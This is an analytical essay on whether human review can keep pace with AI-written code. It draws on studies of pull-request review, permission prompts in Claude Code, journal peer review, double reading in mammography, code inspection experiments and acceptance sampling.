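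Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that they read the plans, but the gap doesn't measure how many more mistakes they catch, because they may also reject a plan when they change their minds or prefer another approach. People may give more thought to one decision about a whole plan than to 50 decisions about its steps, though a sound plan can still include a dangerous command.

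Users can also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This raises the fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle at once, only because the person has stopped checking and so spends less time interacting with each agent.

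### Keeping agents busy and checking their work

An engineer can keep an agent busy by answering its questions and giving it new tasks, but checking its work takes time in proportion to how much it produces. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who concentrates can read 20 to 40. At those speeds, one agent writing continuously produces code as fast as 3.5 to 10 people can read it, and careful review is several times slower than reading.

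Agents spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so suppose one produces just 100 lines of finished code in each 27-minute run. Engineers traditionally recommend reviewing code at 200 lines an hour, so the review takes 30 minutes, and restarting the agent takes another 3. The fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise at once) is then 27/33 + 1, or about 1.8.

A better agent that can work alone for longer barely changes this, provided that it writes code at the same rate:

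| Time the agent runs alone | Code it leaves | Fan-out if she only restarts it | Fan-out if she also reviews every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 100 lines | 10 | 1.82 |
| 2¼ hours | 500 lines | 46 | 1.88 |
| 9 hours | 2,000 lines | 181 | 1.90 |

As runs get longer, she can restart more and more agents, without limit, but she can never review the code of more than 1.9, because each extra minute an agent runs adds 67 seconds of review. For her to supervise ten of these agents and still read everything at the same reading pace, each would have to write less than a tenth as much code per hour.

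## What has happened where AI output grew faster than the number of reviewers?

An engineer who runs ten agents can't read everything they write. A company with hundreds of such engineers has the same problem, but unlike a single engineer, it can ask more people to review, buy review software, or let some changes through unread.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that did all three. They analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, which came to 196,212 pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it into the main code.)

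### A target of twice the output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for the AI tools and set no limit on their use. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

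To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at April 2026 levels of AI use, though the size depends heavily on the statistical method. They couldn't do the same for review because there is only one series of figures for the company's overall supply of reviewers, so the review figures are a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

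| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

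People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number of them. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in pull requests, the number that a person reviewed rose about 2.4 times, and the number with a written comment rose about 1.7 times. Most of the extra reviews per reviewer were silent approvals (those without a written comment). The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

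A reviewer who approved a pull request without commenting may still have read it carefully. Software wrote about half of all the comments on the company's pull requests, so an AI system may often have already raised her point. But she may also have approved the request because the AI system had found nothing, and the records look the same in both cases.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, they found that people were just as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-authored ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Rounds of revision did not increase, which suggests that reviewers had more to say or ask but did not demand more rewriting. Engineers might have used AI for harder changes, so AI authorship may not be what slowed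 the reviews.

By contrast, earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's but were less likely to be accepted, and that they drew more analytical and less social discussion. One possible explanation is that agents in the earlier studies often made small changes, which a maintainer can accept or refuse quickly. The company's AI-authored pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for its other pull requests.

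Delays at the company peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit (a saved bundle of changes) to merge. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through slower human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval instead. Reviewers had not caught up, since among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before output rose sharply.

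### What reverts cannot show

He et al. looked for signs that thinner review was letting more faults through. They counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests and did not become a larger share of a developer's work after that developer adopted AI.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many faults never lead to a revert. Somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. An engineer who discovers that the refund code pays some customers twice will probably add the missing check rather than revert the change. A security hole that no attacker has found yet doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does working code that nobody will be able to modify in two years.

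The revert rate also depends on how closely people check the code after it is merged. Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests, 20 of them faulty, and soon notices and reverts half of the faulty ones, for a total of 10 reverts. If thinner review lets through 40 faulty pull requests of the 1,000, and the team notices only a quarter of them because it now reads less of its own code, the total is still 10.

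In the study, AI-authored pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means engineers seldom used AI to undo a change, or seldom labelled it when they did. The figure doesn't measure how often they later undid changes that AI had written.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to fix their AI-authored work. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging any other pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The test is coarse because it doesn't show whether the fix concerned the earlier change, and it misses fixes by other developers.

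One of the checks on whether developers were doing real work gave a less reassuring result. By the model's estimate, a developer at the April 2026 level of AI use produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Engineers may finally have had time for old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones that review had missed. The company's issue tracker, where staff log faults and planned work, might have shown which, but the researchers did not have it.

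### Hundreds of firms

A company with an unlimited AI budget and a public target for output is unusual. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, studied a much wider group of firms using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering work for its customers. They compared each firm before and after it adopted AI tools, and distinguished agents from assistants, which only complete code that a person is writing.

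The version of the paper that the press covered in October 2026 used data up to March on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 firms. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). But the rate at which firms completed the features on their task lists did not change significantly.

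Review slowed. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each one, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled. Firms moved staff into review, so the share of employees who reviewed code grew 14%, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment.

A new version of the paper came out on November 14. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that its data run to August 2026 and cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and 445 million work events, up from 300 million. The new sample covers more months but somewhat fewer firms, and the October percentages describe the older sample. Woodruff, who writes a newsletter on software, had argued a few days earlier that developers can't read code as fast as the industry now produces it. He writes that the update supports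 this argument with better numbers than he had but proves another of his claims wrong.

A finding of "no significant change" in finished features could still hide a modest rise, because the number of features a firm finishes varies a lot from month to month. Firms might also have started putting more work into each task, but UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of tasks.

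Jellyfish suggested several other explanations when it announced an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 firms and also found no significant increase in features shipped. Coding may never have been what delayed projects, if teams were mostly waiting for design decisions, tests or other teams. Engineers may have spent the time they saved on neglected repairs. Firms may have given AI tools only low-risk work, or it may have been too early for results. Jellyfish has some interest in the first explanation, because its customers pay it to find out where their projects get stuck. Still, any of these could have kept the amount of finished work from rising, even if every reviewer had time to spare.

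The 49% rise in merge time is better evidence that review in particular had become a problem. Reviewers at these firms wrote more comments and sent more pull requests back, whereas at the company that He and colleagues studied, a falling share of pull requests got a written comment. About 80% of the firms used some kind of AI review by March 2026, but according to Infobae, AI systems wrote only 23% of review comments. Most firms seem to have accepted delays when reviewers had more code than they could comfortably handle, while the company with the output target settled for less human review.

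### How a slightly busier queue becomes a much longer one

Queueing theory shows that waiting times can grow much faster than workload. A 49% delay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers had become much slower or had far more work than they could do.

In the simplest model, one reviewer takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. Write s for the average time a review takes, and ρ (rho) for utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that the arriving work fills. A new change has to wait for the changes ahead of it and then needs a review of its own. If T is the average time from arrival to the end of the review, the average number of changes in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by T. Each of those takes s on average, and the arrival rate multiplied by s is just ρ. So:

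T = s + ρT, which gives T = s / (1 − ρ)

| Utilisation | Average time in the system, in review times | If a review takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 5 | 2½ hours |
| 90% | 10 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 50 hours |

These times are in working hours. A reviewer who goes from 80% to 95% of her capacity has 19% more work, but her colleagues wait four times as long. This can happen even if she reads at the same speed and catches the same share of faults.

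The model can come close to Chen and Stratton's October figures. Pull requests rose 23% and the share of staff who review rose 14%, so if total staff stayed the same, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests. If reviewers had been busy 80% of the time, 8% more work would raise that to about 86%, and the average time for a pull request would rise 46%, from 5 times the length of a review to 7.3 times.

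The match is partly luck, because nobody knows how busy these reviewers already were. If they had been busy 50% of the time, the same extra work would have lengthened the average time by only 9%. The model also leaves out that real teams share work among several reviewers, which shortens the wait, and that the time to merge includes the hours authors spend revising. Reviewers also sent back nearly twice as many pull requests, which would add work because someone usually has to look at each one again. The calculation shows that a delay of this size could arise without any reviewer reaching a mental limit, but it doesn't explain the actual delay.

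The formula no longer applies once utilisation passes 100%, because the queue then keeps growing. If 21 changes arrive each day and a team reviews 20, it has 100 unreviewed changes after 100 days and 200 after 200 days. At the company with the output target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Any reviewer who had already been using more than half of her review time would, at the same pace, have had more work than time. She would eventually have had to set aside more time, spend less on each change, or leave some changes to the AI system.

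### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

A third study follows code all the way to the public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The version of May 27, 2026 gives these effects for someone who adopts autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

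| Measure | Multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Infobae, writing in October, gives the number of developers as more than 500,000 and describes the same pattern.

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The result depends on how well one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, while if it is very high, plenty of code can make up for almost no effort. The estimate is 0.25, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, producers would use only about 2.5% less effort per unit of code.

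A worked example shows how restrictive this is. Let X be the supply of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. With equal weights on the two (an assumption that keeps the sums simple), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21%. A tenfold increase in X raises it by 26%, and no further increase in X would add another percentage point. If a second human stage follows on the same terms, the gain from the tenfold increase falls from 26% to 10%. Doubling both X and H would double output. With an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase in X alone would raise output to about 3.2 times its original level.

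This describes a bottleneck very well, but it doesn't identify review as the cause. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity that fits the narrowing, rather than measuring how hard reviewers worked and then predicting how many releases would follow. Anything that stops extra code from becoming extra releases will therefore make the elasticity look low.

Most of the narrowing also happens before review starts, so review can't easily explain it. Lines of code rise 17.3 times, but pull requests, which developers open to ask for review, rise only 2.5 times. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, or developers may ask for several versions and throw most of them away. Some developers may also hold work back because they know their reviewers are busy. But autocomplete, the mildest of these tools, shows the same pattern. It raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by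 10%, and it seems unlikely that 36% more commits overwhelmed everyone's reviewers.

A review bottleneck could more plausibly explain why there were 2.5 times as many pull requests but only 1.3 times as many releases. However, developers may also have put more changes into each release. Many people on GitHub work on their own small projects, where there may be no other reviewer.

Demand also sets a limit, since extra reviewers would do little to help an app that nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new products on four large marketplaces for apps and other software had generally risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new products in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The new products may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

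Demirer thinks AI can speed up some of the later stages. He told MIT Sloan that AI tools can deal with slow processes that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. But much of code review depends on such knowledge. For example, a reviewer has to know why a company's payment system works as it does to tell whether a change will break it.

### More papers for the same referees

Journals ask outside scholars, mostly unpaid, to review submissions. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the quality of the writing fell. The journal's AI Task Force, which reports these figures in an abstract in HKUST's *More Versus Better* (2026), attributes nearly all of both trends to AI-generated writing.

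*AI is flooding peer review*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a study of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. According to the article, many of the additional papers were harder to read, contained more jargon and were less likely to pass review. An editor can spend a good deal of time on a weak paper even if she rejects it without consulting a referee, because she has to read enough of it to be sure.

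Referees have started using AI as well. The task force found more AI-generated writing in reviews, and those reviews were less well written and covered a narrower range of topics than reviews by people. The narrower range could matter more than the weaker writing, because editors ask several referees in the hope that one will notice what another missed. If two referees paste the paper into similar AI systems, the editor may receive the same objections from both and mistake them for independent opinions.

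Growth of 42% in a little over three years is only about 11% a year if it was steady. That is much slower than at the company whose pull requests tripled in about a year, and scholars in the field could probably do enough extra reviewing to keep up. But nothing makes the supply of referees grow with the number of papers. If each paper has three authors and needs three reviews, each author owes one review per submission. If AI then lets the same people submit twice as often, each owes twice as many reviews. AI has saved them time on writing, but they have little reason to spend it on refereeing, since a career depends far more on publishing papers than on judging them.

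The gap could become much wider. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, describes Autonomous Policy Evaluation, a project that produced more than 400 AI-generated economics papers in two months, according to its public dashboard. If the project's small team submitted all of them to journals that use two referees per paper, the papers would need at least 800 referee reports. The team could not plausibly write that many reports for other papers in return.

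Thiel (2026), in *In defense of more and better AI*, reads the *Organization Science* analysis differently. She argues that AI isn't the root of every problem in academic life, and that scholars who use it well could overcome long-standing barriers and bring new ideas to light faster. Some of the additional papers may come from people with good ideas who find academic English difficult. The 42% increase in submissions was also measured over time at one journal, so it would include any increase that had other causes. The journal still needs people to read the additional papers, even if submissions rose for a good reason.

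### Tired minds, or too few hours?

A study would have to find one of two things to show that reviewers had reached a mental limit: that they missed more faults as their workload grew, or that they couldn't review more no matter how much time they had. None of these studies measured the share of faults that reviewers missed. The figures from the company with the output target do allow a rough calculation about time.

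Its developers changed an average of 5,246 lines of code each per month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At the traditional pace of 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output takes 26 hours in the first case and 63 in the second. If developers shared the reading equally, each would have to review for about an hour and a quarter per working day before the increase, and three hours after it. (Some of those lines will have been generated files that nobody needs to read closely, so these are probably overestimates.)

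Nothing in the research on attention or decision fatigue shows that three hours of careful review a day is impossible, though it would be tiring and perhaps some people couldn't keep it up. The median reviewer did far less than that, at least for reviews with comments. Three pull requests a month, at the April 2026 median size of 61 lines each, take less than an hour in total at the traditional pace. But a few people reviewed far more than everybody else, and some of them may well have been close to their limit.

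The cost of review is a simpler explanation. The extra reading comes to about 36 hours per developer per month. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost the company about $3,600 per developer. In April 2026 it spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. Careful human review of the additional code would have cost about four times as much as the tool that wrote most of it, and at that pace reviewers would still have missed perhaps half of the defects. A manager could reasonably decide that an AI reviewer and a quick look from a colleague were better value. Whether that would be the right decision depends on how many defects each kind of review catches, which the company's records don't show.

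The target also discouraged careful review. The chief technology officer counted merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent a morning questioning a colleague's change lowered the count and lost time she could have spent on her own changes. She had no comparable target for catching faults. With these incentives, silent approvals might have doubled even if every reviewer had been rested and had plenty of time.

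The extra time that AI-authored pull requests took is more likely to be an effect of cognitive load, because the comparison held size, author and month constant. If these changes are harder to understand, each reviewer can review fewer per hour. But most of the time between a first review and a merge is usually spent waiting, and the study didn't record how long anyone spent reading. Even if reading did take 20% longer, that would explain little of the gap between the growth in pull requests, which tripled, and the growth in reviewers, which increased by half.

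The company could also have limited engineers' submissions to what their colleagues had time to read. AI would then have saved time without raising output much, but the chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests.

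## Can more reviewers, or a finer division of labour, raise capacity tenfold?

A company whose engineers submit three times as many pull requests could triple its number of reviewers. If the new reviewers each take different changes, the company can review three times as much at the same miss rate, provided they are as good as the existing staff. If they instead recheck changes that a colleague is already reviewing, the miss rate should fall, but the company covers no more work than before.

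The gain from putting several readers on one item is easy to calculate if they miss faults independently, meaning that one reader's miss tells you nothing about whether the next reader will miss the same fault. If each of k readers notices a fault with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

share of faults that at least one reader catches = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, works this out for p = 0.7. One reader catches 70% of faults, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%. Suppose a team has three such reviewers, each of whom can read 100 changes a day, and one change in ten is faulty:

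| Arrangement | Changes covered per day | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads different changes | 300 | 21 | 9 |
| Two people read each change | 150 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| All three read each change | 100 | 9.7 | 0.3 |

If the company releases changes whether or not anyone has read them, it should have its three reviewers read different changes, because they then catch 21 faults a day instead of about 10. If it releases only changes its reviewers have read, putting all three on each change cuts missed faults tenfold, from 3 per 100 changes to about 0.3, but the company releases a third as many changes.

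### When readers miss the same faults

Readers rarely miss faults independently, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured this by showing people each display twice, at unpredictable intervals. The 34 people analysed searched for a T among Ls, and missed 22% of the Ts that stood alone and 31% of those in a crowded cluster.

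If misses were pure bad luck, someone who misses 30% of Ts would miss the same one both times in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If the display alone decided, the figure would be 30%. The researchers worked out where the real figure fell between the two extremes. On average it lay 20% of the way up from pure luck for isolated Ts and 30% for crowded ones. When the miss rate is the same on both viewings, this fraction equals the correlation between the misses, ρ, so we can add it to the formula for two readers:

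share that two readers catch = 1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p)

If one reading catches 70% of faults (p = 0.7) and the correlation between misses is 0.3 (ρ = 0.3), two readings catch about 85%, compared with 91% if the misses were independent. The second reading still roughly halves the number of missed faults. But the letters were simple, and the same person did both readings. Two people with different habits might miss fewer of the same faults.

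The correlation seems to come from the targets that are hardest to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people displays with two Ts. When both Ts were easy to see, people missed the same one on both viewings about as often as chance predicts. When one was faint, they missed it twice in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. If code review works the same way, a second reader will help least with faults that look like correct code, which are the faults people worry about most in AI-written work.

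Mammography provides far more data, because many screening programmes have two people read every scan. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, each read by two radiologists who did not know the other's opinion. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. A further check found six more, and 162 others were diagnosed before the women's next screening.

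If all 866 cancers were visible on the scans, the first reader caught 71% and the two together caught 81%. Independent readers would have caught 92%, so ρ comes to about 0.5. But some of those 162 tumours may have been invisible or not yet present at the time. If none was visible, the first reader missed only 88 visible cancers and the second caught 82 of them, which is slightly better than independence predicts. The true value of ρ is presumably somewhere in between. A software company that tried to estimate ρ from later failures would have the same difficulty, because some faults only show up when the program runs.

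The second reading was also less productive than the first. The first reader raised 3.8 false alarms for each cancer found, while the second reader's extra recalls produced 6.5 false alarms per additional cancer. If the second radiologists had instead read scans from another 99,013 women who would otherwise have gone unscreened, they could have found perhaps 600 cancers rather than 82.

It matters a good deal who the second reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, researchers combined eight radiologists into 28 pairs. Double reading, with a discussion to reach consensus, raised the average share of cancers caught only from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 extra cancers.

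Extra reviewers can also reduce false alarms if someone settles the disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 805,206 women in England. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them for further tests, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%.

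### Four code inspectors against two

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) is a rare randomised experiment on team size in software. It ran for 18 months at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, with developers who were writing a compiler. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two).

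Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but a team of four found no more than a team of two, although each extra reviewer added to the hours spent. Splitting four people into two separate pairs didn't help either. When the author had to fix the defects the first pair found before the second pair met, the typical wait for the meetings to finish doubled from about 10 working days to 20, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after only four inspections.

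The third and fourth reviewers added little, but that doesn't seem to be because reviewers were missing the same defects. If two people each independently catch half of the defects, a third of the defects they find between them will be on both lists. At Lucent, the typical overlap was zero. Reviewers were finding different defects, so adding reviewers should have turned up more.

Porter and colleagues suspect that team meetings limit how many defects larger teams find. Larger teams rejected more of the issues that members had noted beforehand, possibly including real defects, and their discussions turned up no more new defects than those of smaller teams. But if large meetings were the problem, two pairs that met separately should have found more defects than a team of four, and they didn't.

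Chance may be part of the answer. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, and a typical 300-line piece of code yielded three or four real defects, so a modest gain would have been hard to detect. The researchers also couldn't measure what share of the defects each team caught, because nobody knew the total. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports that much of the variation between inspections remained unexplained. The experiment is good evidence that going from two reviewers to four doesn't come close to doubling the defects found, but it can't rule out a small improvement.

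### Leaving it to the other reader

The formula also assumes that people work as hard in a pair as they do alone. Psychologists call it social loafing when they don't. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system cross-checked it less and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Together, the members of a team did no better than one person. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the teams did better than one person.

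Cymek tested whether the same thing happens when people check one after another. About 60 people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E and ignored the letter F. Some worked alone, and others believed that a partner was checking the same images. Partners never saw each other's results, and Cymek combined their scores only afterwards. People who believed they had a partner put in as much effort as those working alone. Two partners together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person alone.

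The pairs found more than the 64% expected of two independent people who each find 40%, because people in pairs scored slightly higher individually (46 to 50%). Two independent people with those higher rates would find 73% between them, slightly more than the pairs did, so the pairs' misses overlapped only a little more than chance would produce. The pairs also took twice as long on each image in total, and Cymek did not test whether one person given twice the time would have done as well.

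In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from the first. For three-quarters of the session, the marks correctly showed every target. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers. Then the marks stopped while targets kept appearing. Second searchers found 34% of these targets, compared with 36% for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So seeing a reliable partner's work made people quicker than the first searchers but did little measurable harm.

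In an earlier study of document checking that Cymek describes, the second checker spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it. This didn't happen when the first checker was less reliable. An engineer who sees that the team's best programmer has already approved a pull request is in much the same position.

A team can avoid this by hiding the first opinion until the second reviewer has finished, and by telling reviewers individually what they missed. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that most centres in a large English screening trial let the second reader see the first one's decision. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that people in high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

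NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. If each reviewer had an independent 5% chance of spotting the mistake, the chance of at least one catching it would have been at least 99.4%. The reviewers may have relied on each other or all trusted the same document, or hardly any of them may have looked at the switches. In each case, the number of reviewers would greatly overstate how well they had checked the switches.

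### Splitting one item among several people

Reviewers can each take a part of the work instead of all reading the same thing. Checking a report's references divides easily. If one person needs 17 hours to check 200 claims against their sources, ten people checking 20 claims each need less than two hours apiece. They need to know what the others found only to notice that two claims contradict each other or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the claims.

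Reviewers can also divide the work by type of fault. Porter and colleagues describe two such methods, active design reviews and phased inspections, in which reviewers make several passes and look for one kind of defect in each. One engineer might check only how the program handles errors, which should reduce her cognitive load because she has fewer questions to keep in mind. But they wrote in 1997 that supporters of these methods had not shown by experiment that they work better. They suggested that many practitioners thought it too risky to give up the overlap between general reviewers and have people look for narrow kinds of problem that might not be there.

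The Lucent experiment tested separate sessions without giving reviewers special roles or checklists, and found no benefit in the separation. Porter and colleagues infer that any advantage of specialised methods must come from how people look for defects, and that better techniques may matter much more than how a company organises its teams.

Dividing the material can help when people would otherwise skip some of it. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24 to 36% of the lesions radiologists miss in mammograms lie in areas they never searched. The paper reports that people search more accurately when they see an image in segments, one after another. However, this method helps one viewer look everywhere rather than dividing the work among several. It may also help less with code, because a fault in a program may span several segments,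 while a lesion usually sits in one place.

Suppose an online shop has two functions for refunds. One returns the delivery charge if a parcel is more than three days late. The other returns everything the customer paid, including delivery, if a parcel hasn't arrived after ten days. Each function does what its description requires, so if two reviewers read one each, both will rightly approve what they read. But when a parcel goes missing, the first function runs on day four and the second on day eleven, so the customer gets the delivery charge back twice. A reviewer who read both functions might notice the double refund.

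The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Ten functions form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and 20 functions form 190. If each of ten reviewers takes one function, every line gets read, but nobody checks how the functions work together. Most pairs may not interact, especially in a well-designed program, but somebody has to work out which ones do. If the team gives that job to one person, she has to understand all ten functions, and her time limits how fast the team can review.

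Everyone else needs some understanding of the whole as well. Suppose the 1,000-line change from the earlier example takes five hours to read carefully, and anyone who reviews any of it first needs an hour to learn what it is for. With n reviewers:

time until they finish = 1 + 5/n hours
total labour = n + 5 hours

One reviewer takes six hours. Ten reviewers finish in an hour and a half, four times as fast, but use 15 hours of labour in total. The review takes at least an hour however many people join in, so splitting it can make it at most six times as fast.

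### Finding the people

Organisations have run very large review operations. Porter and colleagues report that a typical release of Lucent's telephone-switching software contained about half a million new or changed lines and could need roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. In their experiment, inspections took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including the code author's time in meetings. At that rate, a release would need about 11,000 person-hours, or about six people working full-time for a year.

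That was affordable when people wrote the code. At the company with the output target, each developer changed about 12,500 lines a month by April 2026. Inspecting those lines as thoroughly as Lucent did would take 275 hours a month, so the company would need more full-time reviewers than developers. (This is probably an overestimate, because some of the lines will have been generated files and Lucent's figure left out comments.)

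Breast screening shows how a profession can widen its supply of reviewers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes an English trial whose readers included radiographers and breast clinicians as well as radiologists. All had extensive training and had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, so reading everything twice meant about 2.4 million readings. At the minimum rate, that is a year's work for about 480 people.

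A trained reader can judge scans from any of those centres, because mammograms are much alike and she doesn't need to know the hospital's history. Code reviewers are harder to move, because much of what they need to know is specific to one company. The developers who did most of the inspecting at Lucent had all worked there for at least five years, though few were highly experienced in the programming language used.

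Hiring ten times as many reviewers doesn't raise capacity tenfold at the same miss rate if the newcomers miss more faults. Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each catch 70% of faults, and hires ninety who each catch 50%. It can then review ten times as much work, but the average share of faults caught falls to 52%. If two newcomers read each change assigned to newcomers, and missed faults independently, they would together catch 75%, but the company would need 180 newcomers to review the same amount of work.

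Of the three kinds of tenfold gain, extra reviewers can plausibly deliver only the increase in total capacity, and only where the work divides into separate items and the company can find or train enough competent people. Extra reviewers don't make anyone read faster, though splitting an item among them can shorten the wait for a decision. They also don't increase the amount of output vouched for per reviewer-hour. Assigning two readers to each item roughly halves that amount, and splitting an item reduces it too, because every reviewer has to learn the context.

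The cost of review therefore grows at least as fast as the output. The ten-person team in the earlier example needed 100 reviewers to cover everything, and it would need 1,000 if its AI systems wrote ten times as much.

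## Can sampling and triage let one reviewer cover ten times as much?

The ten-person team needs a hundred or a thousand reviewers only if somebody has to read everything. In a bolt factory, an inspector tests a random sample from each batch rather than every bolt, and the factory ships the batch if the sample is good enough. This method, called acceptance sampling, can let one reviewer vouch for far more than ten times as much output without reading faster.

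### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the items in a large batch is faulty. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. If a reviewer checks n items and finds nothing wrong, we can ask how high p could be before a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

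The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If you check n items and find no errors, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 items, that limit is about 1%.

Batch size hardly affects the chance that a sample of a given size will miss every faulty item. If 1% of the items are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain no faulty items 4.2% of the time when the batch is 3,000 and 4.9% of the time when it is 300,000. A reviewer who checks 300 items can therefore make the same claim about either batch, covering ten times as many items as they check in the small batch and a thousand times as many in the large one.

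Reviewing a sample supports a weaker claim about a batch than reading everything would. At an error rate of 1%, a batch of 300,000 items contains 3,000 faulty ones, and finding no errors in a sample leaves them all in place. The sample only helps the firm decide whether to release the batch.

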